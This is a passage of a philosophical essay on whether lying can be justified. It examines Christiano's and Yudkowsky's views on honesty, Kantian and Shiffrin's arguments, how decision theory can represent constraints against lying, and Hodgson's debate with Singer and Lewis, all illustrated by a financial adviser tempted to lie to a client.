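Christiano says he will probably lie if someone asks him a question he does not want to answer and refusing would give the answer away. His test allows this because it does him little harm if people know he does it. They will give less weight to his answers to such questions. He also treats keeping his word as one consideration among others, though often a very large one.

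Christiano thinks the rule "my word is inviolable" asks both too much and too little. The people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any, and someone bound only by the literal meaning of his words is not much more useful as an ally than someone with no scruples. The adviser's misleading remark about checking every figure that goes to the regulator fails Christiano's test for this second reason. A client who knew the adviser would answer her that way would have gone elsewhere, just as she would have if she had known he would say "yes".

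One reader objected that an ideal utilitarian doesn't need a concept of integrity, since he already counts how breaking a promise would affect what people think of him. Christiano replied that such a person should try to stop being an ideal utilitarian as soon as possible, and mentioned Parfit's hitchhiker. The reader was happy to accept this. If the world would contain more utility without utilitarians, he argued, a utilitarian should want there to be none, and his view of what makes an outcome good is unaffected. This seems right as a defence of expected utility as a criterion, but it doesn't help the adviser decide how to answer clients.

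Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay, but with less conviction. When he wrote it, he thought a principle like this could be judged only by its consequences. He had since become more sympathetic to other moral intuitions, and thought that his attempts to justify them on consequentialist grounds had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error. But he was also more convinced by some of the consequentialist arguments, including those based on correlations between one person's choices and another's. He still tried to behave with integrity in a straightforward way.

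### When the audience is hostile

The test makes a person's choice depend on how others would react if they knew what kind of person he was, and others may want the wrong things. Hoffman (2017), in *Taking integrity literally*, considers someone deciding whether to hide Anne Frank's family. If that person imagines that everybody will know he is the kind of person who hides Jews, the test counts heavily against hiding them.

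Christiano replies that his neighbours need only learn that he would behave subversively if he were a dissident, not that he is one. Hoffman answers that someone the Nazis believed this about would still be in danger, because a regime that demands conformity will punish people for having principles of their own, even if they currently agree with it. He concludes that people with this kind of integrity will abandon it as soon as a sufficiently violent gang demands that they do.

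The same problem arises in cases less extreme than the Nazi example. Suppose the adviser's firm wants staff who will tell clients that unchecked figures are sound, and promotes the people it expects to do so. The better the firm is at predicting what its staff will do, the more they gain from being disposed to lie. So being predictable favours honesty only when the people predicting us want honesty and can reward it.

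Hoffman suspects that the solution is to distinguish the cooperative parts of a relationship, where people try to reveal information, from the adversarial parts, where they try to conceal it. Even enemies may need to cooperate to arrange a surrender or limit a war. He doubts that people can calculate on the spot which kind of situation they are in, and recommends having principles instead. He thinks that in a mostly friendly environment, it is worth training oneself simply to inform people accurately. Someone trained this way may respond to a murderer at the door by slamming it, shouting or fighting. Hoffman thinks it is fine if lying also occurs to them, but they should not try to become someone who readily thinks of it.

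### Being honest about when one would lie

Christiano imagines that people know when he would lie. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky proposes that people should be able to find this out by asking. The first part of his code is not to lie when a normal, highly honest person wouldn't. The second is to be absolutely honest about the hypothetical situations where one would lie, when someone asks under the code. He insists that the second part does not excuse breaking the first. For every lie, the speaker should be willing to argue in public that even an unusually honest person ought to tell it.

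His example is a friend who asks him what he was doing last night. If he had been to a film, he would tell her. If he had been on a date with someone who wanted to keep it secret, he would say that he couldn't tell her. But if he had been hiding a marijuana seller from the police, he would lie and say he was at home. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he was at home, 7 per cent that he was at a film, 2.9 per cent that he was on a secret date and 0.1 per cent that he was hiding someone. He says he was at home. If she knows his code, she can rule out the film and the date, and the chance that he was at home rises to 99.9 per cent. But the odds that he was at home rather than hiding someone are still 900 to 1, as they were before he answered.

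Yudkowsky admits that this is still deception, because even a friend who has discussed the code with him will not think of the fugitive every time he says he was at home. So he wants to be able to defend each lie to someone who has never heard of the code.

Yudkowsky does not allow himself to lie about the code itself, even to enemies. If he did, a friend who asked when he would lie could never rely on the answer, since he might secretly regard her as an enemy. But a hostile questioner could use a flat ban to extract secrets. The Gestapo, for example, might ask "Would you lie about hiding Jews?" to find out whether he was hiding any. He relies on Glomarization for such questions, and says that loyal citizens and resistance fighters alike should refuse to answer them.

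Suppose a submarine carries nuclear weapons on half its voyages. If its captain always declines to say whether they are aboard, anyone who asks must still put the chance at 50 per cent. If he says "no" whenever that is true and declines otherwise, declining reveals that the weapons are aboard. Always declining means that he cannot reassure anyone when the submarine is carrying none. This is tolerable for a narrow class of questions, such as who an adviser's other clients are, but nobody could refuse every question that might have an embarrassing answer. Nor can the adviser always decline to say whether he has checked a figure, because the client is paying him partly to tell her.

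Yudkowsky has doubts about his own proposal. He thinks people give little weight to a rule unless someone presents it as absolute, and most people already bend the rule "Don't lie." He worries that they will simplify his code into permission to tell any lie they would admit to if asked the exact question. He also says the idea may be too subtle to use.

### Exceptions the hearer cannot see

Even a well-defined exception makes a speaker's word less reliable to people who can't tell whether it applies to them. An exception for murderers doesn't weaken the client's trust, because she knows she isn't one. But suppose the adviser also lies when the figure is almost certainly right and another client badly needs his time. She can't tell whether either condition holds, so she has to give less weight to every "yes" he gives her.

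Suppose the adviser uses this exception in 5 answers out of 100. In the trust game she gets 40 from a truthful answer and −20 from a lie, so each answer is now worth 37 to her on average. If she could pay someone else 3 to check each figure and guarantee her the 40, she would also end up with 37. Over a hundred answers, the exception costs her 300 and saves the adviser 50. If she could identify an adviser who never made such exceptions, he could charge her up to 3 more for each answer.

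The loss is much greater when she has more at stake. If she would lose 500 instead of 20 by relying on a lie, she needs to be about 93 per cent sure of a truthful answer before she relies on him. An adviser who lies one time in ten, even for excellent reasons, is then no use to her. Some lies still do enough good to justify a hidden exception, but that good has to outweigh both the harm from the lie itself and the value lost because she trusts all his true answers less. Someone who considers only the case in front of him will leave out that lost value.

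### Adopting honesty as a real constraint

A client may also wonder whether the adviser will keep to his policy. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* compares two surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never murder a patient for her organs, because he finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable. Bob would never do it either, but because discovery is too great a risk to him and to the reputation of consequentialism. They are equally good surgeons, and according to the essay, most people would probably prefer Andrew.

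Bob might kill a patient if he misjudged the risk or, worse, correctly saw that this time there was none, whereas Andrew would first have to abandon the basis of his morality. The essay applies the same reasoning to lying, and suggests that we trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who avoids it to protect his reputation. Experiments would have to show whether people do have less trust in those who calculate. If they do, Bob has a consequentialist reason to stop being a consequentialist about murder, and the adviser has one to acquire a real aversion to lying. Christiano's kind of integrity may not be enough, because others may suspect that someone who values integrity for its results will one day find an argument against it.

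This example depends on the surgeons being equally skilled. If they are, a patient who thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Bob would kill her should choose Andrew. But if Andrew's ordinary mistakes killed two more patients in every 10,000 than Bob's did, she should choose Bob. The essay accepts that the right amount of constraint depends on how much trust it earns and how much good it prevents, and claims only that for most people the right amount is more than none. Trust matters more for the adviser than for a surgeon, because his word is a large part of what the client is buying.

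The essay says the change must be nearly irrevocable, since people will otherwise expect a clever enough argument to undo it. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) makes the same point about constrained maximisation. The disposition gives others no assurance if everyone knows that a person can drop it once it has led them to cooperate. MacIntosh distinguishes two forms the disposition might take. It could be a fixed mechanism, such as a strong habit, that makes the adviser tell the truth whatever he wants at the time. Or the adviser could come to prefer honest dealing for its own sake, by enough to outweigh the 10 he would gain from a lie.

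Neither is easy to acquire on purpose. The essay's advice is to embrace common-sense moral intuitions, or at least not to override them, and it suggests that many people who call themselves consequentialists already have more constraints than they think. Readers asked why a consequentialist shouldn't just pretend, and how anyone who had really changed could prove it. One suggested that anger at a lie may be hard to fake, and so may be weak evidence of a real aversion. But another pointed out that a consequentialist can be just as angry about the harm a lie does. If clients can't tell the difference, the adviser gains no extra trust by acquiring the aversion, but he still gives up every useful lie.

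## The case that truthfulness is a constraint, and whether utility can express it

Someone who develops an aversion to lying because clients reward honesty still has a reason for honesty that depends on its results. Many philosophers think honesty should not depend on results in this way. They hold that truthfulness is a constraint, which rules out answering "yes" before the adviser weighs anything. On their view, the hour he would save cannot justify the lie because saving time is the wrong kind of reason, not because an hour is too little.

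### Kant on asking for exceptions

The best-known defence of this view is Kant's short 1797 essay, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied that the duty is the same whoever is asking. He argued that a liar, however kind his motive, wrongs mankind even if he wrongs nobody in particular, because he does what he can to make people stop believing declarations in general, and so to deprive contracts of their force.

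This would be very weak as a prediction, since the law of contract will survive the adviser's "yes". But Kant separates harming someone from wronging him. A speaker whose true answer harms someone by accident has done no wrong. In his view, a lie is wrong even if everything turns out well, because the liar acts on a principle that would make statements useless as a basis for anyone's rights. This is still a weak argument against a single lie. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, calls it "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750. He adds that in Kant's ethics of the 1790s, as opposed to his philosophy of law, truthfulness is mainly a duty speakers owe themselves, because untruthfulness corrupts them.

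In the essay, Kant says that if someone is asked whether he intends to tell the truth in what he is about to say, and he isn't indignant but asks to consider possible exceptions first, he is "already a liar", at least potentially. When the adviser added up his longer table, the lie came to −2, so he would have told the client the truth, but Kant would think that something was wrong with him before he reached the total.

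### Shiffrin on keeping speech reliable

*Speech Matters* (Shiffrin 2014) argues that lying is wrong because it misuses our reliable way of saying what we think, a reason that does not depend on contracts. We need such a way because we can't see into one another's minds, so we have to rely on what people tell us to understand them and treat them as we should. On this account, the misuse is what makes a lie wrong whether or not it deceives anyone, so the student who denies cheating to a dean who knows better does wrong for the same basic reason as the adviser.

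Kate Greasley, one of her critics, objected that this is at best an argument for lying convincingly. If only discovered lies damage trust, a careful liar does no damage. Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, replies that her argument is about which motives people could openly act on while preserving what we need in order to be moral agents, not about predicted damage. If everyone knew that speakers said false things whenever it suited them, nobody could rationally trust what anyone said. People might still trust each other, but they would be mistaken to. So secrecy, which removed three entries from the adviser's table, does not help him here, because his client still trusts him but has less reason to than she thinks.

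Shiffrin thinks the need for truthfulness is greatest between enemies, because two sides who want to end a conflict without violence must be able to believe each other while it is still going on. Simpson, in a review of *Speech Matters*, finds this exaggerated. He argues that since we can rebuild relations with people who have attacked us, we can presumably rebuild them with people who have tricked us. He asks why we shouldn't conclude only that we have good reasons not to lie, which an emergency can override.

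Shiffrin can partly answer the objection by saying that her argument does not rest on consequences, such as how quickly trust recovers. But morality also seems to require saving a life, and it is not obvious why conflict with one required end should always rule out a lie when another required end is at stake.

### Moran on giving one's word

Kant and Shiffrin both say more about speech in general than about the person who hears the lie. Richard Moran is more helpful on the hearer. In *Getting told and being believed* (2005), he distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement, and argues that telling someone something gives her a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does.

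An example from Paul Grice shows the difference. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife embracing Mr Y, he has the same evidence he would have had if he had found the photograph on the floor. If I draw him a picture of the same scene, the drawing alone proves nothing. He has a reason to believe it only if he takes me to be telling him that this happened. According to a review of *The Exchange of Words*, Moran's later book, a speaker who tells a listener something intends her to recognise that he is openly and freely taking responsibility for its truth, and so to gain a distinctive reason to believe it.

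The adviser's client could have looked for evidence, but she asked him instead, and by saying "yes" he takes responsibility for the answer being true. If she knew that he says "yes" whenever doing so is useful, she might still learn something from his answer, as she might from a barometer, but she would be interpreting him rather than taking his word. This explains why she would feel wronged by the lie even if the figure turned out to be right. It does not show that lying is always wrong, because someone could have a very good reason to give a false assurance, just as they could to break a promise.

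### Raz's exclusionary reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described how a commitment can settle what to do without outweighing the reasons on the other side. An ordinary reason counts for or against an act. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education based only on the boy's interests. An expensive school would suit the boy, but if Colin pays for it, he can't leave his job to write a book, as he has long wanted to do. The book may matter a great deal, perhaps more than the difference between the schools, but the promise excludes it from the decision and so doesn't need to outweigh it.

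A commitment not to lie for one's own convenience would work in the same way. If the adviser asks each time whether the hour is valuable enough to justify dropping the commitment, he has only a preference for honesty, which a large enough gain would outweigh. An adviser who has the commitment may still notice the hour and be sorry to lose it, since Raz's reasons exclude acting on a consideration but allow thinking about it. Kant is stricter, because he objects to someone who even asks about exceptions.

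An exclusionary reason also excludes only some considerations. The adviser's commitment might exclude his own profit and convenience but not a threat to somebody's life. He could then lie to a murderer and still refuse to lie for any amount of profit or convenience.

Raz explains what it is to be committed, but someone like Smart will want to know why the adviser should be committed, when the hour is worth something and nobody benefits from his ignoring that. Colin is bound because he made a promise, whereas the adviser may never have explicitly promised honest answers. Perhaps the best reply is that the client hired him partly so that she could rely on his word, and he accepted this when he took the job. It would be odd if he had agreed to give her assurances that she could rely on only when honesty meant giving up less than 5. But this reply works only where the speaker has accepted such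 a role, and many people who lie have not.

### The murderer at the door

The standard objection to constraints on lying is the case of the murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Timmermann points out that the example is much older than Kant, with roots in the Hebrew Bible and in Xenophon. By 1797 it had long been a stock case in academic disputes. In Constant's version, the householder cannot keep quiet, because the murderer threatens to kill him too unless he says yes or no.

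Kant says the householder must still answer truthfully. He imagines that the victim has slipped out unnoticed. If the householder says "he is not here", the murderer may leave and meet the victim in the street, and the householder will then be to blame for the death. If the householder tells the truth, neighbours may catch the murderer while he searches the house. A householder who thinks his friend is upstairs has no reason to find either story likely, but Kant doesn't need them to be. He thinks that someone who tells the truth is not responsible for what the murderer does with it, while a liar is responsible for whatever follows from the lie.

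Most Kantians want to avoid this conclusion, and some do so by arguing that it is narrower than it looks. Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door... One More Time*, reads Kant's essay as being about law, not personal ethics. A lie does not usually take anything that belongs to the hearer, who is free to disbelieve it. So the householder does not wrong the murderer by lying, but the murderer wrongs the householder by using threats to get an answer. On this reading, Kant argues that a court in a just state could never punish the householder for telling the truth, though it might hold him partly responsible if he lied and the lie led to harm. Varden adds that the Nazis were not a legitimate public authority, so no one had a duty not to lie to them.

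This makes Kant less shocking, but it does not answer the householder's ethical question. It does not clearly excuse the adviser either. Varden lists two kinds of lie that wrong a particular person in law. One is defamation, and the other is a lie told in making a contract, which gets the liar something the other person would not otherwise have agreed to. An adviser who gets or keeps a client's business by saying "yes" is at least close to the second.

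Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to act on. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) reads this as a test of whether an act would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same situation used it for that purpose. Falsely promising to repay a loan fails, because lenders would stop believing such promises. But suppose a murderer hides his intentions and asks a householder where his victim is. Lying to him passes the test, because he thinks the householder doesn't know he is a murderer and would therefore believe the answer even if everyone lied to murderers.

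The argument works only if the murderer is deceptive, but Timmermann notes that in the traditional versions of the example he arrives with his sword drawn. Korsgaard accepts that if murderers usually announced their purpose, universal lying might not work, because they would expect it. It would be strange if we were allowed to lie to a sly murderer but not to a frank one. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* rejects even the limited permission to lie to deceptive murderers, arguing that the Formula of Universal Law does commit Kant to a ban on lying.

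Kant's other main test, the Formula of Humanity, forbids using people merely as means. Korsgaard thinks it rules out every lie, because people cannot agree to what they do not know about. Suppose I ask you for a loan, promising to repay it next week, and you know that I won't. You can still give me the money as a gift, or pretend to believe me, but you can't accept the false promise as a promise. A liar works out which statement will produce the behaviour he wants, and so treats the hearer's reason as a tool.

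She concludes that Kant described an ideal of how people should treat each other, and that this ideal needs special principles for dealing with evil. Morality may sometimes permit or even require what the ideal forbids. These principles don't justify the adviser in lying, because his client is not evil and the ideal applies to her in full.

Shiffrin permits the lie in a different way. In some situations, which she calls justified suspended contexts, there is good reason not to presume that people are saying what they think. For example, everyone understands that a host's compliments are meant mainly to make a guest feel welcome. Another such context arises when a murderer asks where the victim is. Scanlon (2017) quotes her as holding that the criminal's aim of using the information to commit a crime suspends the presumption. Shiffrin says that her argument does not depend on whether the murderer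 has a right to the information or has forfeited one. The householder may speak falsely about where the victim is because it would be wrong to supply that information at all.

The permission therefore covers little else. As Simpson explains it, the householder may not invent an elaborate story, or pretend to be the murderer's ally while secretly working against him. Presumably he also may not make a false offer of peace, because Shiffrin thinks a wrongdoer needs to be able to believe people if he is ever to make amends. Someone whose friend is about to die may find these limits hard to accept, especially if only an elaborate lie would convince the murderer.

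Defenders of calculation, following Smart, argued that the accepted exceptions to honesty have only their good results in common. Korsgaard and Shiffrin offer other explanations, such as that the hearer is doing evil or that the speaker could not rightly give him the information. Neither explanation depends on how much the liar gains, and neither extends to the client. But they are harder to apply to the watchman on the Norwegian ferry. He was doing nothing wrong, and Haukelid's lie helped to conceal a bomb that he had every reason to know about. If that lie was justified, it is difficult to explain why without mentioning what Haukelid hoped to prevent.

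### Putting a price on lying

Defenders of expected utility can try to accommodate all this by counting a lie as a bad outcome in itself. This reconciliation would appeal to philosophers who share David Lewis's view that rational agents maximise expected value but that consequentialism is "all wrong as everyday ethics". In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) finds Lewis's combination strange, though not inconsistent, because a person who is both good and rational must then be maximising something other than moral value. Many philosophers are in a similar position. Something like standard decision theory is a popular model of rational choice, but in a 2009 survey fewer than 24 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

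Economists have a simple way of including a dislike of lying, which experimenters have tried to measure. Suppose a lie costs the adviser k in discomfort or self-respect whether or not anyone discovers it. With a 0.05 chance of losing 100, a lie that gains g is now worth

g − 5 − k

so he tells it if g is greater than 5 + k. If k is 20, he refuses to lie for 10 but does so for 30. If k is 1,000, he holds out until the gain exceeds 1,005. A larger k makes him more honest, but only by moving the threshold.

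Navin Kartik's paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) also allows larger lies to cost more. In a simplified version, the adviser rates the soundness of a project on a numerical scale. He gains 1 for every point by which the client overrates it, and an exaggeration of x points costs him k × x². If she takes his rating literally, he does best with an exaggeration of

x = 1 / (2k)

which is 5 points if k is 0.1 and half a point if k is 1. No finite k reduces it to zero, because the first tiny step away from the truth costs almost nothing. (A fixed charge for any lie at all would stop the smallest exaggerations.)

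A client who knows all this will subtract 5 points from each rating. But the adviser then has to add 5 for her to reach the right figure, and he still gains nothing by adding more or less. So he exaggerates every time, deceives nobody, and loses 0.1 × 25, or 2.5, by doing so. Kartik finds that if the scale has a top, ratings of the best projects bunch together there, and the client can't tell them apart.

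This is a plausible model of someone who dislikes lying. It doesn't describe someone who leaves the saved hour out of the decision, because in the model every gain counts, and a large enough gain always outweighs the dislike.

### What an absolute ban requires

The obvious way to express a ban on lying in a utility function is to give lying infinite disutility. But this violates continuity, one of the axioms about preference on which expected utility theory rests. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires that he be indifferent between B and some gamble in which A and C are both possible. Roughly, this means that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for a gain if its probability is small enough. Most of us accept this even about death, since we take a small risk of being killed when we cross the road to buy a newspaper.

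Let A be staying honest and gaining 10, B staying honest and gaining nothing, and C telling a lie. If C is 1,000 worse than B, the adviser will accept a gamble between A and C rather than B if the chance of C is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. If C is a million worse, the chance must be below about 1 in 100,000. If C is infinitely worse, no chance above zero is small enough, so continuity fails, and a single ordinary number for each outcome can no longer represent his preferences.

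If someone assigns lying a utility of minus infinity, the practical results are bizarre. Any plan with the slightest risk of his lying has the same expected utility as a plan to lie constantly, so the calculation gives him no reason to prefer one to the other. He could fix this by comparing plans first by the chance of a lie and using everything else only to break ties. But then he should give up his career to reduce that chance from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. Since two plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, the other things he cares about would almost never affect his choice.

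The risk here is of lying, not of making an honest mistake. If the ban covered all false statements, an adviser who was 99.9 per cent sure of a figure could never state it and would have to stop talking altogether.

A better way to express an absolute ban is for the adviser to strike out every answer that would be a lie and choose among the rest by expected utility. He can usually tell which answers to strike out, because he knows what he believes. A ban on killing the innocent is harder to apply this way, because one may not know whether somebody is innocent.

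The adviser may still be uncertain whether he will give in to temptation later. Nolan mentions Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, who argued in 2006 that decisions under uncertainty pose a very serious problem for non-consequentialist theories. Applied to lying, their argument is roughly this. Suppose the adviser turns down any job with more than a 5 per cent chance of leading him to lie, and he is offered two jobs, each with an independent 4 per cent chance. He may accept either one, but together they carry a 7.84 per cent chance that he will lie at least once, so whether he may take both depends on whether he treats them as one decision or two.

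An absolutist about lying can fairly reply that the ban applies to what the adviser says when he says it, and that his worries about his own weakness are a matter of ordinary prudence. But this reply lets expected utility govern how much he risks lying in future, though not whether he lies now.

A large finite penalty for lying might avoid the problem with an infinite one. If no lie could gain more than 2,000 units of utility, a penalty of 2,001 would rule out any statement sure to be a lie while still letting the adviser take small risks of lying. Whether this captures the constraint depends on whose lies are penalized.

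### One lie to prevent five

Suppose five junior colleagues are each about to lie to a client, and the adviser can stop them only by falsely telling their manager that the clients have cancelled. If every lie is bad by 2,001, their lies total 10,005 and his is 2,001, so by this calculation he should lie. Raising the penalty doesn't change the result, and neither does comparing plans by the number of lies before anything else, because one lie is still fewer than five. An instruction to minimise lies therefore requires him to tell a lie that an instruction not to lie would forbid. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick similarly argued that respecting rights is different from minimising the total number of violations.

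The case looks awkward for Shiffrin, because if reliable speech is so valuable, it seems the adviser should protect it by lying once. Shiffrin replies that her approach neither adds up effects across people nor requires anyone to maximise, so the five other lies don't give the adviser a reason to act on a liar's motive himself. To a consequentialist this sounds like caring about something and refusing to protect it, but we do value some things in this way. T. M. Scanlon observes in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who betrayed a friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much he valued friendship.

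Expected utility can reproduce the ban on the adviser's lie if his utilities are agent-relative, meaning that the value of an outcome may differ from one agent to another. His own lie lowers his utility by 2,001, and his colleagues' lies don't lower it, or at least lower it much less. Leaving the manager alone now has the higher expected utility for him. Some philosophers deny that a theory with such values is still consequentialist. Nolan thinks it is, and that the disagreement is mostly about how to use the word.

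Agent-relative values also help answer an arithmetical argument against the view that lies are bad in themselves. Suppose a person tells 5,000 lies in a lifetime, and a charity can save a life for $5,000. If a lie is more than 1/5,000 as bad as a death, the lies a newborn baby will tell are worse than its death would be. If a lie is less bad than that, we should lie to get a dollar for the charity. But the part about the baby assumes that everyone's lies count equally. Someone who puts a special value on his own truthfulness can refuse to lie for a dollar without concluding that a baby's death would be better than the lies it will tell. He still has to say whether he would lie to save a whole life. If he would, he accepts that enough good can outweigh his honesty. If he wouldn't, he is in the same position as Kant's householder.

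Making utility relative to the agent isn't quite enough. Suppose the adviser knows that he will weaken and lie to five clients next week unless he lies to his manager today and gets the week off. All six lies would be his own, so lying today gives the better total. To prevent this, a lie he tells now must count for more than one he will tell later, and next week the extra weight must move to next week's lies. We can choose numbers that do this, but we know which ones to choose only because we already know that the constraint forbids lying now, and we change them whenever they conflict with it.

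### A function drawn around the behaviour

A person who values honesty may see nothing wrong with wanting both to do well in life and not to betray the truth, since no law of rationality requires him to pick one. If a critic replies that he would win more often by lying, he can say that the critic's definition of winning leaves out half of what he wants. A slogan for this is that the utility function is not up for grabs, since expected utility theory leaves his ends to him.

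The critic can answer that if any utility function is allowed, nobody ever fails to maximise utility. Any series of actions, however foolish, maximises a function that assigns 100 to exactly that series and 0 to everything else. A utility function should describe what somebody really wants, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to avoid their own lies, this week's more than next week's, whatever the consequences.

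The honest person has a good reply to part of this. Wanting to be both honest and prosperous is a very ordinary wish. He may also doubt that honesty comes in amounts that he could trade for other things. If people can already rely on his word completely, he can't become more honest, and if he is asking what he would have to give up to be more honest, they can't yet rely on it completely. But this second point is an argument against putting his honesty into a utility function at all.

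One way to tell whether a utility function describes a genuine preference, or has only been fitted to someone's choices afterwards, is to see whether later choices could prove it wrong. Suppose the adviser refuses to lie for a gain of 20 and lies for a gain of 30, both with the usual expected loss of 5 from discovery. His k must then be between 15 and 25, which predicts that he will lie to another client for 45. If he refuses, either the model is wrong or something about this client matters to him. If we respond by giving him a different k for each client or occasion, the model will fit whatever he does and predict nothing. The axioms can lose their content in the same way. John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, even someone whose preferences seem circular can claim to be comparing different things each time.

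So a stable, finite dislike of lying belongs in the theory and helps explain what people do. The theory can include an absolute constraint only by assigning special utilities for the speaker and the moment, and perhaps for murderers too. Those utilities correctly describe what the honest person will do, but they don't explain why. If we ask him why he told the client the truth and he answers "because a lie had a utility of −2,001", we learn only that he was strongly against lying. He would be giving the kind of reason Moran describes if he answered "because she was relying on my word".

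A defender of expected utility need not claim to give that reason. Nolan notes that a rational agent doesn't have to think about maximising anything, as long as his choices fit the theory's description in the right way. On this modest view, the theory is a test of whether a person's preferences are consistent, and what they should be is a question for ethics. That seems reasonable, but a defender who accepts it gives up the argument for lying. In the adviser's first sum, saying "yes" came out ahead because the sum included saved work and lost business but no separate entry for falsehood. If he may add any entry he likes, the advice to lie whenever lying comes out ahead no longer settles when he should lie, and an adviser who never lied could say that he was following it.

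## Whether people who calculate every statement could believe one another

Shiffrin thought that nobody could rationally trust people who were known to lie whenever it suited them. The philosopher D. H. Hodgson had argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that people would have no reason to believe one another if they all chose each statement by its consequences and knew this about one another. He thought this would be true even if they were unselfish, perfectly rational and wanted the same things.

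In the earlier trust game, a utilitarian adviser seemed to avoid this difficulty, because telling the truth brought 80 in total and lying only 30. But those totals apply only if the client is already relying on his word, and Hodgson asks what reason she would have to do that.

### Hodgson's circle

The argument is easiest to follow in steps.

1. Everyone is a perfect act-utilitarian who never miscalculates, and everyone knows this about everyone else.
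2. A speaker will therefore tell the truth only if doing so has the best consequences.
3. A true statement does good by leading the hearer to believe it and act on it. If she ignores it, it does no more good than a false one.
4. So the speaker has a reason to tell the truth only if he thinks she expects the truth from him.
5. The hearer knows this, so she has a reason to expect the truth only if she thinks that he thinks she expects it.
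6. He knows that too, and so on without end. Neither of them ever finds a reason that doesn't depend on what the other expects.
7. So he has no reason to prefer a true statement to a false one, and she has no reason to believe him.
8. Being able to inform one another is extremely valuable, so these people do worse, by their own standard, than people who simply follow a rule of telling the truth.

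Hodgson thought promises failed in the same way, since keeping a promise does extra good only if someone was counting on it.

His utilitarians don't overestimate the value of their lies or favour themselves. He says the harm arises "quite independently of the misapplication of that principle", so a defender of calculation can't reply that they should calculate better. But the argument doesn't obviously show that act-utilitarianism is false, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* points out. It may show only that people should not always live by it. Expected utility would then remain a criterion of right action, but there would be a serious objection to using case-by-case calculation to decide what to do.

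### Singer's replies

Peter Singer answered Hodgson in a 1972 article, "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?" He found it hard to imagine why a perfect utilitarian would ever lie, since such a person has no selfish or malicious motives. The MIT handout gives the example of "you look lovely in that hat", a lie that might do good even among utilitarians, because they still have preferences about how they look. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, adds that benevolence is a motive for lying, and she expects paternalistic lies to flourish where no rule forbids them. Even if a perfect utilitarian had no reason to lie, it wouldn't follow that he had a reason to tell the truth.

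A more ingenious reply is that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose a traveller asks which of five buses goes to the station, and she is as likely to believe the answer as to reject it. If the speaker names the right bus, she catches it half the time. If he names a wrong one, she catches the right bus only if she rejects his answer and then picks correctly from the other four, a chance of ½ × ¼, or 12.5 per cent. So he should tell the truth, and once she realises this she should believe him.

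With only two possible answers, the advantage disappears. The handout's example is "Is there a late train out of the city on Monday evenings?" If she rejects a false "no", she knows that there is one, so a true answer and a false answer each inform her half the time. Singer thought people could always rephrase such a question to allow more answers. But if the added answer were that there is a late train and the moon is made of cheese, both people would ignore it.

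Even with five buses, Singer's reply depends on the traveller already taking "bus 4" to mean bus 4. If the speaker always named the next bus on the list, saying "2" for bus 1 and "1" for bus 5, a traveller who knew his system would still catch the right bus every time. So if she will either take his words literally or guess, Singer's argument gives him a reason to prefer the truth to a random falsehood. But it doesn't explain why she would take his words literally.

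Singer also argued that utilitarians have a reason to tell the truth because it helps to build a valuable practice. Hodgson replied that to form a habit of truthfulness, utilitarians would have to stop calculating in the cases the habit covers, which he regarded as partly rejecting act-utilitarianism. The handout adds that one lie does little damage to an established practice, so the practice gives only a weak reason against lying. Both objections seem stronger once the practice exists than at the start. When nobody yet knows what to expect, people might learn a good deal from a single true statement, and a utilitarian could then choose to make it for its own consequences, without adopting any habit.

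Singer proposed that "I promise to come" could mean roughly "I expect to come, because I now think it will be best, and I have taken your reliance on me into account". According to the handout, such a promise would probably be less useful than an ordinary one. Singer's version is closer to a forecast, and the hearer knows that the speaker will revise it if his estimate changes.

### Lewis's buttons and Gibbard's tennis match

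David Lewis replied to Hodgson in a three-page paper, "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from the premises in his description of them. Hodgson says that they are rational, that they are utilitarians, and that they know these things about each other. He doesn't say that they speak a language or remember past events, but his description allows for both.

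Lewis imagines two utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. The result is good only if both press the same colour. One tells the other that he has pressed red. By Hodgson's reasoning, this message is useless. Lewis adds the premise that each will be truthful about what he knows whenever it is best for the other to have true beliefs about it. True beliefs are clearly best here, so the second person believes the message and presses red. Both can follow this premise and still be utilitarians, because telling the truth to someone who will believe it has the best consequences.

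The premise fits Lewis's theory of conventions, which he had set out in a book three years before. As the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis* summarises it, a convention is roughly a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem. For example, drivers in many countries keep to the right. Keeping to the left would work just as well, but each driver has a good reason to keep to the right if the others do. Lewis thought a shared language involves a similar convention of being truthful under one particular way of matching sentences to facts.

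Allan Gibbard had given a similar answer in his 1971 doctoral dissertation. Two utilitarians agree to play tennis, and each will go to the courts only if he thinks the other is likely enough to be there. Gibbard supposes that both know that people in their society have kept such agreements, which gives each a reason to go.

### Piper's rejoinder

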